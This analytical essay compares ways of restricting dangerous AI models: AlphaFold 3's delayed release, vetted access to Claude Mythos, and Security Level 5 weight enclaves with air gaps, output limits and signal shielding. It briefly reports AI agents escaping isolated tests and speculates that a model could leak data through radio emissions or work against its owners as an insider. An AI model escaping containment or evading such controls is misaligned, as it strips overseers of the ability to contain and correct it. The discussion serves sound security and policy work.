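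Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, tested the model on PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein–ligand structures. A prediction usually counts as correct if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's predicted and actual atom positions is below 2 ångströms, a little more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. AlphaFold 3 did far better than traditional programs, even though those were given the protein's real structure.

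Abramson and colleagues also listed faults in AlphaFold 3. In 4.4 percent of the PoseBusters predictions, part of the ligand was a mirror image of the correct form. The model sometimes predicted a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape, though it usually gave such regions low confidence. The human protein cereblon is open when alone and closes when certain drugs bind to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases.

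### Six months with only a web server

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on May 8, 2024, with an outline of the algorithms but without the program or its weights. Outsiders could use AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial use that allowed ten predictions a day. It accepted ligands only from a fixed list, so a chemist could not try a new compound, although one of the paper's main claims was that the model could predict how drugs bind.

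Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without success. He and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They objected that turning the published outline into a working program would take months, and that even then nobody could fully check the copy against the original. They submitted the letter on May 14, 2024, and Retraction Watch reported on it that day in *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. After more than 500 people had signed, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. By the end of May the letter had over 1,000 signatures.

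DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20 predictions a day, and *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* later gave it as 30. Even that was far too few to check the paper. Abramson and colleagues got their best antibody results by running 1,000 seeds for each of the 71 structures in their test. The server runs one seed per job, so repeating the test would have taken 71,000 jobs, or more than 19 years at the original limit of ten a day. A reader of Retraction Watch suggested getting a dozen students to log in. At 20 jobs a day each, they would have needed about ten months, and the weights were released before then.

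The limit affected some scientists much more than others. Dunbrack said in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* that a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins could get by with a few jobs, but people developing new methods need to run thousands. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University said that without the model's weights, outsiders could not study how it succeeds and fails. His group had done this for AlphaFold 2 by building OpenFold, a version they could retrain, which would not have been possible through a website. They found that a model trained only on proteins made of coils could still roughly predict the flat sheets found in other proteins.

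DeepMind released the code on November 11, within the six months it had promised. Anyone could download it for non-commercial use but had to apply for the weights. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told users of a molecular graphics program that approval took two or three days. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), only non-commercial organizations such as universities and government bodies could use the weights or their output. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the release as inference code, which runs the trained model, so a group that wanted to retrain the model on its own data still had to write the training program.

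### Commercial reasons and a small virus filter

DeepMind said it restricted AlphaFold 3 to a web server to balance access for researchers against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report reprinted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic was using the model to look for drugs.

*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that biosecurity was one of several factors the journal considers when a paper comes without code. But *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, a commentary published by the biochemists' society ASBMB, points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code. That reason is also unlikely, given the company's own assessment. After consulting more than 50 experts, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Our approach to biosecurity for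 AlphaFold 3* that the model was safe to release and added no material risk beyond what other structure-prediction tools already posed.

DeepMind used the server to test a filter for future models that might be more dangerous. The server refuses sequences that closely resemble those of a small number of viruses. EMBL-EBI's *A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server* puts failed jobs at less than 0.1 percent of the total, including technical failures, so the filter rarely affects users. That figure doesn't show whether the filter would stop a determined person.

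### What outsiders found

Once outsiders had the weights, they could test the model on thousands of structures, but they needed ones it had not been trained on. The standard version of AlphaFold 3 had trained on structures published up to September 2021, which might have included some of the PoseBusters answers, so DeepMind had used a separate version for that test. Researchers in Basel built a later set called Runs N' Poses. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026), which uses the set, describes it as 2,600 protein–ligand structures with measures of how closely each resembles the training data.

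The Basel group reported in 2025 that AlphaFold 3 and three rival models did well on familiar kinds of structure and much worse on unfamiliar ones. This is a serious weakness for drug discovery, because chemists usually look for compounds unlike known ones. A single average score, such as the one from PoseBusters, can hide this weakness.

Predictions that AlphaFold marks as highly reliable may still be wrong. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekada biyoloji devrimi* reports that laboratory tests confirmed only 30 of 83 such pairings of herpes virus proteins, or 36 percent. The newspaper does not specify the version of AlphaFold, and experiments can miss real pairings, so the true error rate may be lower.

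Restricting access mainly delayed the large tests that outsiders design. It did not hide every fault, because DeepMind had disclosed several itself. The license still hinders some comparisons. *BioEmu2* (2026) compares structure-prediction models but leaves out AlphaFold 3 "for licensing reasons" two years after DeepMind released the weights. If a host lends out an isolated model under strict terms, researchers might study competing models instead.

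### Open rivals within months

Other developers built their own versions without waiting for the weights. Chai Discovery, a startup, released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after AlphaFold 3's publication, and reported a success rate of 77 percent on PoseBusters, compared with 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. A group at MIT released Boltz-1 in November, about a week after DeepMind released the weights, and allowed commercial use. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, described its version, Protenix, in January 2025. The developers chose which comparisons to publish, but the Basel group included all three models in its independent test and found that they shared AlphaFold 3's main weakness.

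These developers could draw on DeepMind's published outline of its algorithms, training data from public sources, and AlphaFold 2's code, which had been open since 2021. The developer of a hazardous model would presumably publish less, so its rivals might need more than four months. If the developer announced the model, its rivals would still benefit from knowing that such a model was possible.

The number of rivals also matters, because isolation stops protecting anyone when the fastest of them releases an equal. Suppose that $n$ groups work independently, that each needs $\tau$ months on average, and that a group is as likely to finish in one month as in any other. The average wait for the first is then

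$$\frac{\tau}{n}$$

If five groups would each need 20 months on average, the first will finish after about four months. Isolating one copy could therefore gain little time even when every rival is fairly slow.

More open models have become available since then. NVIDIA's *Example Requests* describes a service for running OpenFold3, which, like AlphaFold 3, predicts complexes of proteins, DNA, RNA and ligands. In May 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf) reported on an open atlas of proteins made with another tool, ESMFold2. By September 2026, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* could compare four models on 526 protein–ligand predictions, 274 protein pairs and 170 antibody–target pairs.

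Isomorphic may still be ahead with its Drug Design Engine, which only it and its partners can use. In Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), the two companies say that the engine has "unprecedented precision". Outsiders can't run their own tests on it. They had the same problem with AlphaFold 3 in the summer of 2024, although they could at least use that model through a website.

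### The open database

By contrast, DeepMind released the code and weights for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in 2021. That year it also set up a free database of predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute, EMBL-EBI, so biologists can look up a protein without running the model. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions. In November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) counted over 3 million users in more than 190 countries, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries.

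Semafor's *Google's biology tool 'revolutionized science'* (2025) reports that thousands of studies cite the database, and DeepMind says that over 30 percent of AlphaFold-related research is aimed at understanding disease. These figures measure how much scientists use the model, but individual projects are better evidence of how much it speeds up their work. Griffin and colleagues describe an Oxford group that used AlphaFold to help determine the full structure of a malaria protein. The structure showed where antibodies that block the parasite's spread attach to the protein, which could help in designing a vaccine.

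The database has also grown in areas where a hazardous model would cause concern. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that the database gained almost two million predicted complexes. According to Cumhuriyet, it now has 8,028 pairings of proteins from 23 families of viruses that infect humans. EMBL-EBI presents its collection on viruses with pandemic potential as a resource for vaccines and antiviral drugs. AlphaFold Server blocks requests to model some viral proteins, but anyone can download predictions for many others.

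### How many users would remain

The database gives a rough idea of how many scientists would lose a useful predictor if only the weapons laboratories could run it. Assume that the three laboratories have 45,000 staff between them, a round figure, and that 3 million people would otherwise use the model. If $S$ is the number of staff, $f$ the fraction of them who would use it and $U$ the number of users under open access, the share who remain is

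$$\frac{fS}{U}$$

| Laboratory staff who use the model | People | Share of 3 million users |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 45,000 | 1.5 percent |
| One in ten | 4,500 | 0.15 percent |
| One in fifty | 900 | 0.03 percent |

Even the highest figure means losing 98.5 percent of users, and it is unrealistic because most weapons staff have no reason to study proteins. The calculation also assumes that every employee has the necessary clearance. However, the shares may be too low because the 3 million includes everyone who has used the database since 2021, even people who looked up one protein and never came back. If only 300,000 were regular users, the shares would be ten times as large, but the laboratories would still account for at most 15 percent.

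Almost none of the million users in poorer countries would remain, since most of them could not get a US clearance.

### Questions through intermediaries

The host could let outsiders submit queries for cleared staff to run and review. Isomorphic has set up a similar unit to run its Drug Design Engine for governments and non-profit organizations during new outbreaks, so the scientists who need the results don't have to operate it themselves.

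How many people such a service could help depends mostly on how many questions each of them asks. Suppose that $I$ intermediaries each handle $q$ questions a day for $D$ days a year, and that each outside scientist asks $r$ questions a year. The service can then support

$$\frac{I\,q\,D}{r}$$

scientists. If each question takes 24 minutes, including the review of the answer, an intermediary can handle 20 in an eight-hour day. With 1,000 intermediaries working 230 days a year, the host could answer 4.6 million questions.

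| Questions per scientist per year | Scientists served | Share of 3 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 460,000 | 15 percent |
| 100 | 46,000 | 1.5 percent |
| 10,000 | 460 | 0.015 percent |

Intermediaries are a great help to people who ask few questions. The host would need about 6,500 of them, or one in seven of the assumed laboratory staff, to let each of the 3 million users ask ten questions a year. But the service would be nearly useless to Dunbrack's method developers, who need thousands of predictions to find out where a model fails. The host would therefore keep many ordinary users but lose most of the people able to check the model thoroughly.

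AlphaFold Server is also an intermediary, but it works automatically. EMBL-EBI says that the server usually models a moderately large complex in three to six minutes, and nobody has to review the result before the user receives it. An isolated host could match that speed only by relying on a software filter to screen its outputs.

### Who needs the hazardous abilities

These estimates may greatly overstate the loss, because few database users would need the abilities that made a model hazardous. Someone who studies how sperm binds to an egg doesn't need help making a virus more infectious. If the developer could release a second model without the dangerous abilities, as Arc tried to do with Evo 2, most people would lose little. If 1 percent of the 3 million, or 30,000 scientists, needed the restricted model and each asked 100 questions a year, about 650 intermediaries could answer them all.

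The 1 percent is a guess, and the argument works only if the developer can remove the dangerous abilities without damaging the rest. If it can't, the sperm researcher loses the model along with everyone else. The 30,000 would also include many of the people who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs. They might need thousands of predictions during an outbreak, when waiting for answers would do the most harm. At 10,000 questions each, the same 650 intermediaries could serve only about 300 of them.

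## Claude Mythos Preview and Security Level 5: vetted access compared with isolation

DeepMind put AlphaFold 3 behind a website to protect a business, but Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it considered the model dangerous. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, so Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. It chose vetted access, in which approved organizations use a model through its developer's service and never receive the weights. Security specialists have also drawn up plans for Security Level 5, under which a developer would keep its weights on isolated networks much like Livermore's.

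### Project Glasswing

Anthropic worried most about zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so have had no days to repair. California's emergency services office (Cal OES) warned in its bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On April 7, the day of the launch, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

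Mythos could help a bank find and repair a software flaw or help a criminal find it and break in, so Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, in a program called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It pledged up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026).

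Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That is about 200 each in under two months. The figure is good evidence that the model was useful, although it comes from the company that sells it. We can't tell from it how many of those flaws the partners have repaired, or how many an older model would have found in the same code.

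Anthropic chose who got access to Mythos, and in April it had left out CISA, the federal agency that helps banks and power companies defend their computers, although other government agencies were using the model (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). The company had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, but without access CISA couldn't run its own tests. In the weapons program the government decides who needs access, whereas under vetted access an agency with a strong claim may have to wait for a company to agree.

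In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. By then, according to Cal OES, someone had already gained unauthorized access to Mythos. Cal OES says Anthropic reported revoking that access and finding no other problems with access. Revoking access stops someone who uses the model through a service, but not someone who has copied the weights.

### One model under two names

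The current version, Mythos 5.2, is for scientists as well as security teams. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, each group applies through its own verification program, and prices start at $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Anthropic normally keeps the questions and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. It is preparing a system that would run the same automated checks on records stored on the customer's computers, but customers would still use the model through Anthropic's service and would not receive its weights.

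Anthropic also sells Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. If those tasks are typical, the safeguards hinder most scientists very little. Confining a model like AlphaFold to the weapons laboratories, by contrast, would exclude at least 85 percent of its users even on generous assumptions. However, the safeguards may hinder people who study dangerous viruses more than the average score suggests, and Anthropic chose which results to publish.

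Fable and Mythos are the same model sold under two names, so a thief who copied Fable's weights could run Mythos without the safeguards. Vetting Mythos customers therefore protects against misuse but does almost nothing to prevent theft.

### The June directive and the limits on Astra

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, while keeping Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later, the Trump administration ordered it to stop foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the government had never before applied export controls directly to an AI model. Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed another one letting developers volunteer their models for government review before release.

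Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, presumably because it could not tell which of them were foreign nationals. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the leading bodies that test advanced models, also lost access, so a measure meant to protect the model cut off some of the people best able to assess its dangers.

More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the administration to withdraw the order. In a letter quoted in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of the signers regularly used other models for such work, including open-source ones. If they are right, the order took a tool away from defenders and left attackers with adequate substitutes. The signers had an interest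 in getting their tools back, but anyone with access to several models could test their claim by running them on the same code.

The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Its notice mentioned no others, so foreign partners may have waited longer. Anthropic has since released two newer versions to vetted customers.

OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities and sold the rest. On September 1 it rated the model's cyber risk as Critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began a wider rollout of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it planned to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a program called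 Daybreak. Anthropic's latest comparison of models includes a cybersecurity score for "GPT-6 Cyber", which seems to be OpenAI's name for the less restricted version.

### From RAND's scale to a draft standard

RAND, a research organization that has long advised the US government, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024, two years before Mythos. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels for model weights, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Level 1 is enough to deter hobbyists, while Level 5 should withstand the most capable states. The levels measure protection against theft and don't cover misuse by people with legitimate access, so a company could reach Level 5 while its model still gives dangerous answers to paying customers.

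RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them can skip the cost of training. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas because, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out, nobody can memorize a file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights, the techniques for building a model, found them far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Isolating the weights therefore doesn't prevent a rival from learning how to train a similar model.

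Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people who wanted to make Level 5 available to US companies within three years. By March 2026 more than twice as many were involved, and the target had moved to 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains drafts of the requirements that take longest to meet, such as those for buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

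The main intended customer is a company whose AI does most of its own research. It would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access, so it would lose few customers by keeping the model behind an air gap. A scientific predictor is nearly the opposite case, because most of its value comes from use by scientists who work elsewhere.

### How a weight enclave works

The draft describes an air-gapped network containing a smaller, more strictly guarded area called a weight enclave. Suppose a chemist at a terminal on this network asks whether a compound will bind to a protein. Her question goes into the enclave, where the model runs, and an answer comes back. She can't open the weights or run her own program next to them, because the enclave's machines run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how much data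 can leave, so even a thief who defeated every other defence would get the weights only slowly.

That limit works if the weights are much larger than the answers, an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state openly. For some scientific models it is false. If a host wants a complete copy of a model of size $S$ to take at least $T$ days to leave, and each answer has size $a$, the model can send out at most

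$$\frac{S}{aT}$$

answers a day. With a period of three years and weights of two bytes each, the limits are:

| Model | Data allowed out per day | One-page answers (2 kilobytes) | Molecular structures (1 megabyte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 1.8 gigabytes | 913,000 | 1,826 |
| 1 billion weights | 1.8 megabytes | 913 | About 2 |

A large language model could answer nearly a million questions a day under this rule, but a small model that predicts the position of every atom in a molecule could deliver only about two predictions a day, even to cleared users on the same site. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need. The chemist might receive a single number for how tightly her compound binds. But staff would have to test and sign each new analysis program first, which would seriously inconvenience people who develop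 new ways to analyse structures.

The draft also calls for chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, so that someone who controls the rest of the computer cannot read them. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not fully meet this requirement. Some of their protections depend on the ordinary processor beside them, and manufacturers don't design commercial chips to resist physical attack. Adding such features takes years because engineers must include them before a chip goes into production.

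Computers give off faint radio signals as they work, and a spy with good equipment might reconstruct data from them. The racks in an enclave must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of

$$10^{100/10}=10^{10}$$

or ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues mention one more reason for the shielding, which is that an advanced model might be able to vary the signals deliberately to communicate with someone outside.

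### Level 5 beside weapons-laboratory practice

NIST, the US standards agency, also thinks supercomputing is a good starting point. In July 2026 it published a draft, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), that looks for gaps in the security of AI data centers with the help of experience from high-performance computing. The Level 5 draft and the practice of the weapons laboratories compare as follows:

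| | Level 5 draft | Weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Air gap; two encryption devices from different makers on every line between sites | Air gap; encrypted lines between the three laboratories |
| Incoming files | Quarantine, automatic screening, and human review of doubtful files | One-way link that usually takes 10 to 15 minutes; users check their own files for viruses |
| Outgoing data | Hardware limit on the amount leaving the enclave | Two classifiers read each text file, and an operator carries it out on tape |
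| Users' own programs | Not allowed beside the weights | A normal part of the work |
| Hardware | Chips that keep the weights encrypted outside the chip; shielded racks | Commercial processors behind guards and locked doors |
| Staff | Five levels of private vetting, with new checks every 13 to 18 months | Q clearance, need-to-know and Sigma compartments |

The networks are much alike, but the laboratories trust their staff more. They let a cleared physicist write a program and run it on secret data, and they rely on human reviewers to catch secrets before they leave the network. The Level 5 draft relies more on hardware, partly because companies can't investigate their employees as thoroughly as the government can. The companies' background checks use a form modelled on the government's, but draw only on sources that private employers may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues doubt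 that these checks are enough against a foreign intelligence service, and list the problem among their open questions.

The Security Level 5 draft seems better for protecting weights. Wen Ho Lee copied secret codes at Los Alamos alone, over 70 days, while nobody looked at the records. Under the draft, two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and the limit on outgoing data applies whether or not anyone is watching.

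The same rules would be hard on visiting scientists. Every terminal on the network must be in a guarded room, with two staff from the highest of the five levels present at all times. Only staff at that level may enter without an escort, so a biologist with a lower level could use the model only while one of them accompanied her, and the host would have to pay for both the biologist and her escort.

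### What Level 5 would cost

Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's scale, expects full-size Level 5 facilities to require tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that the government own them and run them with companies, as it does the Energy Department's laboratories. If a facility cost $20 billion and served 30,000 scientists for ten years, the cost of each scientist's access would be

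$$\frac{\$20\text{ billion}}{30{,}000\times 10}\approx \$67{,}000\text{ a year}$$

before anyone paid for running it. Most laboratories could not afford that. In practice, military and intelligence users would probably share the bill, and might then get most of the machine's time.

A predictor whose training is finished needs much less. Nevo wants the government to begin with small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that builders could start on such Level 5 facilities now, using proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, like Livermore's link for incoming files. RAND accepts that fixed software, limited connections and restricted entry make such a facility unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials.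 RAND's timing is broadly consistent with the 2028 or 2029 target, because Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect training and research.

The task force hopes that a prepared company could switch to Level 5 within six months of deciding to. That would be slow for a model found to be hazardous only after training. The weights would have weaker protection until the switch was complete, and by then public models, at their recent pace, would have closed most of a 10-point lead on Epoch AI's index. One of Nevo's pilot facilities could host the model immediately if it had already been built with enough capacity.

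Nevo gives no estimate of lost productivity, and such estimates are harder to find than estimates of cost. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, describes people who believe that protecting AI from states is impossible or would slow research too much to be worth it. He calls that view reasonable but thinks protecting weights in particular is sometimes worth the trouble. Isolation would hinder research on new models most. Engineers could not experiment with code beside the weights, and staff would have to carry large files between enclaves at different sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training one model across several sites might become infeasible. Isolating a finished predictor would avoid most of these losses, and the rest would fall on scientists who could no longer access it.

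Companies have little reason to pay for all this themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each additional layer of protection costs much more than the last, while the benefit goes largely to the public. It also says only a government can do some of the work, such as detecting foreign agents among the staff.

Companies do have a reason to build classified AI services, because the government pays for them. On July 30, 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos announced that they would run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside secure government-accredited data centers for US intelligence and defence agencies. Leidos will handle accreditation and secure design (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Like NNSA's secret cloud with Amazon and the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, the arrangement protects the customer's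 secrets rather than the model.

### The reported break-in to classified systems

Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on June 11, 2026, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in only hours, according to KIRO 7. He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks. If the statement were literally true, a classified network would be a poor place to keep such a model.

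On June 23 an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which KIRO 7 carried. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, and that within hours it had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) also stresses the difference between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

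An anonymous official has confirmed that the test took place and that the model found flaws quickly, but the claim that it broke into almost everything still rests on Warner's account of what Rudd told him. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press. "Almost all" is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems the agencies tested or how they chose them. Shashank Joshi, whose article in *The Economist* helped to spread the quotation, later wrote that taking it literally would be a mistake. He inferred that the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out those caveats.

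According to Straight Arrow, the NSA reportedly used Mythos in the test to probe its own networks, so its staff had presumably given the model some way to reach them. The test is therefore weak evidence that a model could cross an air gap from outside. It is better evidence that networks behind an air gap have flaws, as GAO's auditors had already found at Los Alamos in 2009. An agent as capable as Mythos, running on the same network as the weapons codes, might find a route to them that no employee had noticed.

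The Level 5 draft does not yet include measures aimed specifically at a model that works against its owners. Thiergart and colleagues leave those to later versions, but they describe such a model as a kind of insider threat and expect many of the defences against spies to work against it too.

AI agents also escaped from supposedly isolated tests in 2026, and by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, as Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). Those agents could run programs and try network connections, which a predictor that returns only a probability can't do, so neither the escapes nor the NSA's test is direct evidence that such a predictor would escape. They are a good reason not to connect it to software that runs commands. A dishonest user could still ask the predictor whether a piece of code has a flaw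 and then exploit that flaw herself, but the host's problem would then be misuse of a dangerous answer rather than an escape.

### Theft, misuse and attack under the two arrangements

Isolation is clearly better against theft. Anthropic has to keep its weights on machines that customers can reach through its service, and a state with years to work on it may find a way to reach the weights. Customers can also train another model to imitate the answers they collect, which is why Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the things to protect. Anthropic can check its records for this, but an isolated host has fewer customers to watch and can limit what they take away. To get the full benefit, Anthropic would also have to isolate Fable, which shares the weights, and give up Fable's business.

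Against misuse by permitted users, isolation helps mainly by excluding people. Suppose that each of $n$ users has a small chance $p$ of trying to misuse the model in a given year, and that monitoring catches a fraction $c$ of the attempts. The expected number that succeed is

$$np(1-c)$$

Suppose a company has 20,000 vetted users and catches 95 percent of misuse attempts, while an isolated host has 500 users and catches only half, because the company's specialists can't see the host's records. If each user makes $p$ attempts on average, the company would miss $1{,}000p$ attempts and the host $250p$. The host would miss a quarter as many attempts but serve one-fortieth as many users. If the company cut its list to 5,000 users, it would miss the same number of attempts as the host and still serve ten times as many users.

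These numbers are invented, and a Q clearance might lower $p$ enough to change the result. The host could also improve its monitoring by employing cleared specialists from the company. But the calculation does not depend on the air gap. A company could require stricter background checks and admit fewer users while keeping the model on its own servers, where it can correct a faulty filter and see the effect the same day.

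Vetted access can also be more open to outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave a foreign institute access to Mythos without giving it a clearance or the weights, until the government stopped this. The June directive and CISA's exclusion in April show that such access depends on both the company and the government, and that either can withdraw it just when an independent opinion would be most useful.

If the model itself might attack, whether vetted access or isolation is safer depends on what the model can do. A customer who lets Mythos act on a connected network risks damage to other people's computers. Isolation would contain that damage but put everything else on the isolated network at risk. A predictor without tools poses little risk under either arrangement, and a cautious host could reduce that risk further by putting the predictor on a separate isolated network with no weapons codes or test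 records.
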